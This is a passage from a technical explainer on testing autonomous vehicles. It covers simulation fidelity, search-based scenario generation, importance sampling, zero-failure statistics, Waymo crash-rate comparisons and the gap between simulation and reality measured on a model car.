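Skipping the sensors saves the most computation. In object-level simulation, the planner receives the true positions and speeds of nearby objects. This is a reasonable way to test planning and control, but it cannot show whether the perception network would miss a pedestrian, because that network never runs. Full sensor simulation generates camera images and lidar points, so perception does run, but the results depend on how well the simulator imitates glare, wet roads and reflections. Simulators can also simplify vehicle motion. The kinematic bicycle model, a common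 shortcut, merges the left and right wheels and ignores tyre slip, so the simulated car never skids.

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine companies. The experts judged a simulator's fidelity by its purpose. A simulator that is good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing perception.

Waymo's campaign relies heavily on real sensor data. Drivers act out a conflict on a test track with a safe margin, and engineers then change the other car's position or speed in the recording until the situation becomes dangerous. Waymo generates the sensor data entirely by computer when a scene is too dangerous or impractical to stage, for instance at high speed or with a light-rail train.

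The surrounding traffic can be replayed from a recording or generated by a model. Replayed traffic is realistic as long as the test car does what the original car did. If the new software brakes earlier, the recorded driver behind doesn't react and runs into the test car, a crash that an attentive person would have avoided. Replay can also hide a defect. If a recorded driver braked to let the original car merge, that driver brakes again in every replay, even when the new software merges too aggressively. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay insufficient for this reason and argues for traffic that reacts.

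Reactive traffic is also necessary for "what if" questions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports simulations of what would have happened if Waymo's test drivers had not taken over, and lists the predicted contacts alongside the real ones. No recording shows how other road users would have responded in those cases, so a model has to predict their responses.

The model of other drivers also needs checking. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a public benchmark that simulates road users for eight seconds and compares the distribution of their behaviour with that in more than 570 hours of recorded driving. A good score means the simulated traffic behaves realistically overall. It is weaker evidence about the rare, reckless drivers that a safety campaign most needs to simulate, because they contribute little to the average.

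### Scoring a run

The simplest score is whether the car hit anything, but that score is the same for a near miss and an uneventful drive. Testers therefore add continuous measures. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 8 m/s has 2.5 seconds left. If both cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite even when they are only two metres apart, so testers also measure the minimum distance. Separate checks cover traffic rules such as red lights and speed limits.

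Some collisions are unavoidable, so a count of crashes needs a baseline. Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the conflict as it develops. It simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best outcome, an advantage no human has. To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model within each group of related scenarios, both in collisions and in events likely to cause serious injury. Scoring each group separately prevents good results with cars from hiding poor ones with cyclists.

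In crash simulations that Scanlon (2026) reports, Waymo's software prevented 12 of 16 collisions and the reference driver prevented 10. The software also reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the reference driver. A difference of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence by itself, but the software had the lower injury risk in every event. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a new reference driver, ReD, developed with TU Delft.

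The scoring rules also define what counts as a failure. Waymo's collision count excludes impacts that involve only the rear of its car and impacts while the car is stationary. The campaign doesn't cover whether an emergency swerve causes a crash with a third vehicle. It also doesn't cover sensor failures, which Waymo examines by other methods.

### Grids, random draws and pairs

Once the parameters and scores are chosen, the obvious plan is to simulate every combination of parameter values. The table assumes ten values per parameter and 30 seconds per run on one computer.

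| Parameters | Runs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| 4 | 10,000 | 3.5 days |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 11 months |

More computers help, but each added parameter multiplies the work by ten again. A coarser grid needs fewer runs but can miss the failure. In the cut-in example, five evenly spaced values per parameter, including both ends of each range, give 25 runs, of which exactly one ends in a collision, at a gap of 10 metres and a speed difference of 8 m/s. If the tester instead divides each range into five equal parts and uses their midpoints, all 25 runs pass, the closest with 2.5 metres to spare. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites earlier work in which grids missed scenarios more critical than any they included.

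Random sampling doesn't need more runs with every added parameter, but it is slow to find small failing regions. The collisions here occupy about 0.8% of the parameter space, so 100 uniformly random runs have a 46% chance of missing them all. If the samples follow the distribution of conditions in real traffic, engineers can also use them to estimate the failure rate.

Combinatorial coverage is a compromise in which the tester covers every pair of values of any two parameters at least once, rather than every full combination. Six parameters with five values each have 15,625 combinations, but a well-chosen set of 25 runs contains every pair. Such a set reliably finds a failure that depends on two particular values, such as low sun and a white lorry. It may well miss a failure that also requires a wet road, because 25 runs can cover at most a fifth of the 125 combinations of values for any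 three parameters.

Waymo also favours breadth, but its engineers concentrate on scenarios of intermediate difficulty rather than trying to sample every vehicle colour or speed. A conflict that any driver would avoid, or that no driver could avoid, doesn't distinguish good driving from bad.

### Guided search

A guided search uses the score of each run to choose the next run. In the cut-in example, it can start in the middle of each parameter's range, change one parameter at a time and keep any change that reduces the smallest gap.

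| Gap at cut-in | Speed difference | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 4 m/s | 24.7 m |
| 20 m | 4 m/s | 14.7 m |
| 20 m | 6 m/s | 11.0 m |
| 10 m | 6 m/s | 1.0 m |
| 10 m | 8 m/s | −3.3 m (collision) |

Even if the search tried one wrong step for every right one, it would need only nine runs. It then takes smaller steps around the collision to trace the edge of the failing region. At a gap of 10 metres, collisions start at a speed difference of about 6.5 m/s, and at a speed difference of 8 m/s, they start when the gap is below 13.3 metres.

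The search succeeds here because the score falls steadily as the runs approach the failure. If a perception network misses a white van only at one particular angle, runs on either side of that angle look safe, so their scores don't guide the search toward the failure. Guided search can also keep sampling one failing region and miss the others.

Bayesian optimisation suits campaigns in which each run takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model to the completed runs and uses it to predict the score, with a margin of uncertainty, for parameter values that haven't been tried. It then chooses the next run either where the predicted score is bad, to follow up known weak spots, or where the uncertainty is large, to explore. It works best with few parameters, because with dozens the model needs many more runs to make useful predictions.

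Other failures depend on a sequence of events, such as a pedestrian who hesitates, steps back and then runs. Adaptive stress testing, which *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, searches for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

maximise P(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) subject to *s*ₜ ∈ *E*

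Each *s* is a state of the simulation, each *a* is an action of the surroundings, and *E* is the set of failures. A reinforcement learning algorithm controls the surroundings, with a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for improbable actions. A crash that needs one 1-in-1,000 event therefore earns a higher total reward than a crash that needs three independent 1-in-50 events, whose combined probability is 1 in 125,000.

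The most likely failure isn't always a useful one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that adaptive stress testing tended to produce crashes that no driver could avoid, and to produce the same kind repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures. *Dynasto* (2026) addresses similar concerns by using reinforcement learning to control the other vehicle's behavior and an evolutionary search to set the starting positions.

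All these searches need a machine-readable description of the scenario. *Scenic* (2020) describes a programming language, also called Scenic, in which a tester can write that a car starts somewhere in the next lane, 10 to 50 metres ahead, and changes lanes at a random moment. Each run of the program produces a different concrete scenario. The companion toolkit VerifAI runs each scenario in a simulator and checks it against a precisely stated requirement, such as "the gap stays above two metres at all times". According to *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021), the results guide further sampling. One of VerifAI's samplers, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of scenarios, keeps those with the worst results, and shifts the next batch towards them.

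*VERIFAI* (2019) used the pair to generate variations of a real accident in which a driver turning left hit an autonomous car going straight through an intersection. Testing these variations shows whether a fix works only for the exact speeds and positions in the accident report. Newer tools extend the approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system. *VAST* (2026) connects Scenic to AWSIM, a simulator that works with Autoware, and *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) adds a language model to scenario generation.

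### Two simulators, different failures

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulator affects a campaign. They tested Autoware Mini, a smaller relative of Autoware, with a crossing pedestrian and a vehicle cutting in, and the motion planner FrenetiX with a motorway lane change. Both systems also drive real research vehicles. Each was tested in a detailed simulator (CARLA or BeamNG.tech) and a faster, simplified one. For each set-up, they ran an evolutionary search six times, for two and a half to six hours per run. The search combines and mutates the most dangerous scenarios found so far. The experiments took more than 27,000 simulations.

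SimFusion, the paper's own method, uses both simulators. It uses scenarios that have run in both to learn where their results are likely to agree, and uses the detailed simulator where they are not. The table gives averages per campaign and includes only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed.

| Scenario | Simplified simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
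| Crossing pedestrian | 17 failures in 663 runs | 76 in 360 | 247 in 410 |
| Cut-in | 0 in 613 | 129 in 320 | 177 in 305 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 in 273 | 16 in 70 | 44 in 118 |

The most striking result is in the cut-in row, where six campaigns in the simplified simulator, totaling about 3,700 runs, found no confirmed failures, while the same search in CARLA found more than a hundred per campaign. The simplified simulator gave Autoware Mini the true positions of obstacles and used a bicycle model for the car's motion. Because both simplifications applied at once, the comparison can't show which one caused the search to miss the failures.

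In the cut-in scenario, a time to collision below half a second counted as a failure, so many failures may have been near misses. An evolutionary search also produces close variants of scenarios that have already failed. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar cut-in failures, the detailed simulator alone had found 83% of the groups and SimFusion had found all of them, a smaller difference than in the raw counts. SimFusion also missed some failures. In a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in the simplified simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one. The confirmed failures were confirmed only by a second simulator, and none involved a real car.

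### Simulators built from recordings and learned models

Artists and programmers traditionally build the streets in a simulator by hand, and the results often look unlike camera footage. A newer approach reconstructs a scene from recordings. One popular technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a cloud of tiny translucent blobs. A computer adjusts their colours and shapes until the blobs reproduce the recorded images. The simulator can then draw the scene from nearby viewpoints that the camera never occupied.

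*Cam2Sim* (2026) tested how such a reconstruction affects driving. A driving system completed a route in the real world, then attempted it in an ordinary simulator and in one with reconstructed images. It failed every run in the ordinary simulator and finished every run in the reconstruction, where its paths were also closer to the one it drove in the real world. The results are preliminary, but they show that poor graphics can make a system fail in simulation on a route it can drive in reality.

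*Dash2Sim* (2026) builds scenes from ordinary dashcam videos. Its developers couldn't check every label by hand, so they tested whether the recovered route, the surrounding objects and an independent map were consistent with each other. In 2,201 scenes from 17 cities, the recovered drive scored above 90 on a standard driving metric. This check catches a car that appears to drive through a wall, but it gives little evidence of whether a perception network would respond to the images as it would to real ones.

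Reconstructions fail when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera captured the view from there. Waymo (2026) lists coping better with such departures as one advantage of its Waymo World Model, a generative model that produces camera and lidar data together. The company adapted it from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the road.

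The announcement shows simulated scenes to illustrate the model's realism but gives no measurements of fidelity. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes two ways to measure it: testers can compare the simulated data with real data, for instance in the statistics of lidar returns, or check whether the driving software reacts in the same way to both. Both methods need real data from a comparable scene. Waymo could get this for an ordinary junction, but it has little real data on encounters with elephants. Fidelity is therefore hardest to establish for the rare scenes that make a generative simulator attractive.

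### Failures, fixes and clean campaigns

Engineers still have to sort the long list of failures. They first repeat each failed run, because some failures don't recur. People interviewed by Song and colleagues described critical failures that appeared only occasionally and took several teams to trace, and they knew of no general remedy. Engineers next separate out simulator errors, such as a car that starts inside another, and crashes that nobody could have avoided. They then group the remaining failures by cause, so that fifty variants of one late braking decision count as one defect.

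Waymo has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, too many for people to review every run. It uses an AI system called the Critic to flag unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving for human engineers. Engineers may never see the problems the Critic misses, so its miss rate matters as much as that of any other test instrument.

A failure that remains after this sorting may indicate a real defect. Engineers can confirm the defect by reproducing the failure on a track or finding the faulty decision in the software. Waymo also uses track tests to check that its simulator produces the same outcomes as the real car.

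After a fix, developers have to rerun the whole scenario library, because retraining a network can change its behaviour in scenes unrelated to the defect. A variant of adaptive stress testing searches for situations in which one version of a system fails and another does not. New variations of the scenarios also matter, because software that is repeatedly tuned against the same scenarios may improve on those but not on similar ones.

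A defect can persist after a fix, as happened with Waymo's cars in late 2026. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6, but within days three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company then filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. It is unclear from these incidents whether Waymo's simulations lacked such lanes or included versions that the software handled correctly.

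A simulation campaign that finds no failures supports a claim only about the scenarios that were run and the sensor, traffic and vehicle models used. Adding scenarios extends the claim, but the experts Song and colleagues interviewed had no established method for deciding when the scenarios were numerous or realistic enough.

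## Estimating rare failure rates from tests

A run of tests without a failure limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. In the braking example, 300 random manoeuvres without a violation indicate a rate below 1%. Carmakers have to demonstrate far lower rates, such as one death in 100 million miles, and the number of tests needed rises in inverse proportion to the rate.

### The zero-failure rule

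Suppose a car fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. It then passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is slightly less than e⁻ⁿᵖ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%, so that a car with a failure rate of *p* or more would pass by luck no more than once in 20 attempts:

e⁻ⁿᵖ ≤ 1/20, so *n* ≥ ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

The same formula works for miles, with *p* as the failure rate per mile. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives this formula for the stopping distance in ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

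The rule often rejects cars that are safer than the target requires. A car that fails half as often as the target allows has only a 22% chance of completing 3/*p* trials without a failure. Even a car with a tenth of the allowed failure rate has about a one-in-four chance of not passing the test.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rules out extending a test after a failure until the average looks acceptable again, because this gives an unsafe car a second chance to pass. A tester who wants to allow one failure can plan from the start to drive 4.74/*p*. If the tester extends the test to that length only after seeing a failure, the chance of approving a car exactly at the limit rises from 5% to 7.6%. A serious failure may also force the manufacturer to modify the car, and the modified car needs a new test.

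### Deaths per mile

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and for some claims hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. Because this would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before release.

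The US road-safety regulator has since published newer figures. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* put the death rate for the first half of the year at 1.02 per 100 million miles. The zero-failure rule then gives

ln(20) / (1.02 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 294 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 13 years. With the full-year rate for 2025, which NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts at 1.10, the distance is 272 million miles.

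Those miles would show only that the car is no worse than the average. Showing that it is better can take many more miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 14 billion miles if the car really causes 20% fewer deaths, and about 600 million if it causes 80% fewer.

The calculation also assumes that engineers know nothing about the car before the test, which isn't true of any released car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a researcher whose team reworked RAND's problem, argues for asking how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. Suppose a car's true rate is either 0.1 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles, and it drives 50 million miles without a death. Engineers who initially gave the higher rate a 10% probability should lower that to 4%, while engineers who started at 50% should lower it to 28%. Because the result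 depends so much on starting confidence, a manufacturer that relies on a modest number of miles has to justify that confidence with design analysis, simulation or proof.

### Importance sampling

Simulation makes it practical to run more trials, but plain random sampling still requires too many to estimate the rate of rare failures. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so an error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If the probability of failure is one in a million per run, observing 100 failures takes about 100 million runs, or 95 years on one computer at 30 seconds per run.

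Importance sampling draws scenarios from a riskier distribution and then corrects for having done so. The tester needs *p(x)*, the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic, and chooses a second distribution *q(x)* in which dangerous scenarios are more common. After running *n* scenarios drawn from *q*, the tester calculates

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *I(xᵢ)* × *p(xᵢ)*/*q(xᵢ)*

where *I(xᵢ)* is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 if it did not. If *q* makes a scenario 1,000 times more common than it is in traffic, each failure in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average the two effects cancel exactly, provided that *q* can produce every scenario that fails in real traffic.

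As an idealised example, suppose a perception network misses a lorry only if the sun is low, the lorry is white and it is crossing the road. Each condition holds in one scenario out of 100, independently of the others, so the network fails once in a million scenarios. The tester now has the simulator generate each condition with a probability of 46.4%. All three coincide in 10% of runs, and each failure has the same weight:

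(0.01/0.464)³ ≈ 0.00001

With equal weights, only the number of failures is uncertain. The relative error is √((1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × *n*)), which falls to 10% at *n* = 900. Those 900 runs should contain about 90 failures, giving an estimated failure rate of 90 × 0.00001/900, or one in a million. The computer finishes in seven and a half hours instead of 95 years.

The example favours the method because the tester already knew what causes the failure. Suppose that this cause accounts for only half of the real failures. The other half come from an unrelated cause, which is also a one-in-a-million event in traffic and which *q* produces once in 100,000 runs. A campaign of 900 runs will almost always miss the second cause, and its estimate will be half the true rate, with a misleadingly small error margin. About one campaign in 110 will include a failure from the second cause. That single failure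 has a weight of 0.1, which raises the estimate to about 56 times the true rate of two in a million. The method is still unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over very many campaigns is correct, but no manufacturer runs its campaign thousands of times. If *q* never produces the second cause, even the average is wrong.

A common check for uneven weights among the sampled failures is the effective number of failures, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one failure out of 90 carries half the total weight, the effective number is about four. The check can't detect a cause of failure that the campaign never sampled, so testers have reason to mix some ordinary random scenarios into *q* and to look for new kinds of failure by other means, such as a scenario search.

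Long runs with many road users make the weights harder to control, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios of *p* to *q* for every decision by a simulated driver. In a 20-second run with ten decisions a second, a 10% difference between *p* and *q* at every decision can compound to a factor of about 190 million.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, dealt with this by using a neural network to make simulated drivers more aggressive only at critical moments. The drivers behaved as in recorded traffic nearly all the time, so most of the ratios stayed at 1. Training such a network is also a rare-event problem, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives it nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones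 together, which made the data "dense". They then tested a real car on a motorway track and an urban track, with virtual traffic around it. The method reached its crash-rate estimates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic. These estimates are for the simulated traffic, and they match the real crash rate only to the extent that the traffic model is right.

### Where the figures can go wrong

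An error in *p(x)* causes an error in the estimated failure rate. If the sun is low in two scenarios out of 100 rather than one, the true failure rate in the lorry example is double the estimate, and more runs make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The rarest conditions matter most here and have the least data. Road tests can also misrepresent how often hazardous conditions occur. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* requires the route to cover the relevant hazardous scenarios sufficiently, since 300 million miles on dry, empty roads would satisfy the formula but provide very little evidence of safety.

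Trials that resemble each other are not independent. If 300 runs consist of 30 different situations with ten near-copies of each, they bound the failure rate at about 10%, not 1%. Real driving has the same problem, because a fleet passes the same junctions every day and one foggy morning affects all of its cars at once.

Software updates make failure rates hardest to estimate when failures are rare. Suppose a release covers 20 million miles without a death before the next one replaces it. By itself, that record only shows that the release causes fewer than 15 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 15 times the current US rate. Adding the miles of earlier releases gives a tighter bound but requires assuming that the new software is no worse, which is usually what the manufacturer wants to establish.

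The accuracy of a failure rate estimated in simulation also depends on whether the simulated car fails in the same situations as the real one. Importance sampling may concentrate tests on the unusual scenes where the simulator is least accurate.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Driverless fleets have now driven far enough to check some of this directly. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the distance in RAND's problem, but Waymo drove those miles after release, whereas RAND asked what a developer could show before release.

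Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the car was parked. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports. The intervals are standard Poisson intervals for Waymo's count and don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark, so they are too narrow.

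| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The most independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers. They studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Their main difficulty was that driverless operators had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing. They therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes left after exclusions met that standard,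 even counting doubtful cases.

Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), and for crashes with nonfatal injuries it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The judgements about reporting are subjective and the mileage figures come from Waymo, but only a very large bias could produce a gap of this size.

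The size of the reduction in a given city depends heavily on the human baseline. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. In Phoenix the two figures are 1.95 and 1.33, and Waymo's correction for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police explains almost all of the difference. The same correction raises the San Francisco figure only to about 1.87. Most of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because dense districts have more crashes. But the injury crash rate of Waymo's cars in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is 90% below Waymo's benchmark and only about 64% below the corrected area-wide one.

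Both baselines include people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone. Beating them is easier than beating a sober, attentive driver, and nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Empty cars also lower the injury rate without any better driving, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the insurance institute's data were empty. Empty cars can't explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo car.

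The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 404 and 169. Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern and could also distinguish striking another vehicle from being struck. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often than into human-driven cars, and the interval for that figure includes no difference.

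Some records with no failures provide very little information about the true failure rate. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in three of its cities, meaning it had none there, and the zero-failure rule gives the highest serious-crash rate that is still plausible for each city.

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes | Human benchmark per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
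| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Atlanta the upper bound is above the human rate, so the record there is compatible with cars that are somewhat worse than people.

Estimates quickly lose precision when a category contains few crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, giving a ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is consistent with anything from far fewer crashes to nearly four times as many. With five times the mileage and a wider definition of an injury crash, Waymo reports nine injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

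The data do not yet establish whether driverless Waymos have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The insurance institute's data contain no fatal crash of a driverless Waymo. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about 1.1 in Waymo's 50 million miles, with about a one-in-three chance of having none. (This rate is twice the national one partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, while the national rate counts deaths.) Over 271 million miles, average drivers would have had about six. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and considers its mileage too small for a significant result. Any fatal crashes it has confirmed from police reports are among its three serious crashes. One fatal crash would be significantly fewer than the expected six, but three would not.

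Both comparisons exclude freeways, and their rates pool many software releases from only one company. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage, so it can include every company that reported driverless crashes to the regulator. The mix can show that a fleet has relatively few intersection crashes, but not how often the fleet crashes overall, because doubling the crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

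## How well simulation results carry over to real vehicles

Researchers measure the reality gap by running the same scenario in simulation and on a real vehicle and comparing the results. They call the mismatch in sensor data the perception gap and the mismatch in vehicle motion the actuation gap. Either can cause a behaviour gap, in which the car takes a different path or fails in one setting and succeeds in the other.

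### Measuring the three gaps

A tester can measure the perception gap by placing an obstacle at the same spot in front of the real camera and the simulated one and comparing the pictures. Structural similarity (SSIM), a common score, compares brightness, contrast and local patterns, and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. For lidar, the tester can average the distance between matching points in the real and simulated scans. Neither score accounts for which differences affect the driving software. A floor of the wrong colour lowers SSIM far more than a blurred lane marking does, but the network might be unaffected by the colour and react badly to the blur.

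Testers can measure the actuation gap without using the perception system. They send identical throttle, steering and braking commands to the simulated and real vehicles, then compare how far they travel, how tightly they turn and how quickly they stop.

To measure the behaviour gap, testers compare the vehicle's paths in simulation and reality, and count the failures in each. They often compare paths using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any pace but never backwards, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both reach the end. This distance can be large even when nothing is wrong, for instance if the car passes a box on the left in simulation and on the right in reality, so testers need the failure counts too.

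### One model car, two drivers, four set-ups

Lambertenghi and colleagues measured all three gaps on the small vehicle and indoor rig described earlier. Their end-to-end driver, a Dave-2 network, was trained on nearly 180,000 images from 50 real laps of one laboratory track. Their modular driver detected obstacles without learning, by grouping nearby points in the depth data, and a conventional planner steered around them. The modular driver's results therefore concern simulated sensor data in general rather than neural networks.

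The laboratory track had two layouts. The easy layout had both obstacles on straight sections, with plenty of room to react. The harder layout had one obstacle on a bend and the other immediately after it. A third test took place in an unfamiliar room with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a busier background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Failed runs | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
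|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy layout, each driver | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder layout, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder layout, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the harder layout, the end-to-end driver completed every real run but left the road in every simulated one while avoiding an obstacle. All its training images came from a real camera, and the simulated pictures looked different, with an SSIM of only 0.21 in scenes with obstacles. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing added a real vehicle but kept the simulated pictures, and the driver still failed every time. In mixed reality it received mostly real pictures, with an SSIM of 0.93, and the failures disappeared. Both of these set-ups moved the same real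 vehicle, so the pictures must account for the difference. (The high score is partly built in, because most of a mixed-reality picture is the live camera picture.)

The paths show the same pattern. On a track only four metres across, the Fréchet distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in simulation, 3.55 metres with the vehicle in the loop and 0.30 metres in mixed reality.

The modular driver had the opposite problem. It failed none of its simulated runs but half of its real ones, with two collisions and two lane departures. To find the cause, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The driver then completed all eight runs in both settings, and the Fréchet distance between simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres, so the failures came from perception rather than planning. On the real car, obstacles showed up late in the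 depth data, and the simulated data was too clean to reproduce this delay.

With the vehicle in the loop, the modular driver failed twice, but neither failure matched those in the real world. It hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place. In mixed reality, it hit the same obstacles in the same places as in the real world, and left the lane at slightly different points.

The end-to-end driver's results reversed in the unfamiliar room. It failed all three real runs, on average after just over a third of the track, but completed all three simulated runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this happened because the simulator's visuals stayed the same, so the network never saw the new surroundings in simulation. The modular driver, which never used the camera, passed in every setting.

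The simulated vehicle's motion was also inaccurate. Given the same throttle commands for three seconds, the real car covered 2.87 metres on average and the simulated car 0.87 metres more. (The published average speeds are inconsistent with these distances, since the simulated car's is lower.) The simulated car also turned too tightly. Its turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres on left turns, and 0.16 metres smaller than the real car's 1.14 metres on right turns. Testing with the real vehicle removed most of these errors, although its stopping distance was 5 centimetres too long, compared with 2 centimetres too short in pure simulation. The inaccurate motion caused none of the modular driver's failures, since even the poorly simulated car finished every run.

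Mixed reality introduces errors because the rig has to draw each virtual obstacle in exactly the right place. The researchers compared the outlines of real and inserted obstacles by dividing the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover. A single obstacle 120 centimetres ahead scored 0.90. Two obstacles side by side at 160 centimetres scored only 0.29, probably because the lens distorts the edges of the picture. This misalignment alone could change how a driver behaves when it passes close to obstacles at the edge of its view.

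### False alarms and false reassurance

This small study produced both false reassurance (simulated successes that would be failures on the road) and false alarms (simulated failures that would not happen on the road), because simulation removes some difficulties and adds others. The simulator left out sensor noise and a distracting background, which made weak driving models look good. It also produced images unlike anything in the training data, which made a competent model look bad.

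The end-to-end driver showed both errors with the same simulator, so no fixed correction, such as assuming that real failures are half as common as simulated ones, could have made its results accurate.

The *Cam2Sim* experiments described earlier also produced false alarms. False alarms waste engineers' time, and they can do harm if a team retrains its network to cope with the simulator's images. False reassurance is more dangerous, because engineers usually investigate only failures.

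The small number of model-car runs limits how far they can support these conclusions. By Fisher's exact test, if two set-ups had the same failure rate, a split as lopsided as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur about once in 126 comparisons. A split as lopsided as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would occur about once in 13, and the one in the unfamiliar room about once in ten. The false alarm is therefore well established for that layout. The evidence for the modular driver's false reassurance comes more from the bypass experiment than from the counts.

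Mixed reality and the real world could still differ considerably despite the matching counts, because four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. The researchers also kept repeating the real runs until they had at least four successes, which affects the measured rate. Each configuration repeated a single layout, so the comparison covers three situations rather than 126.

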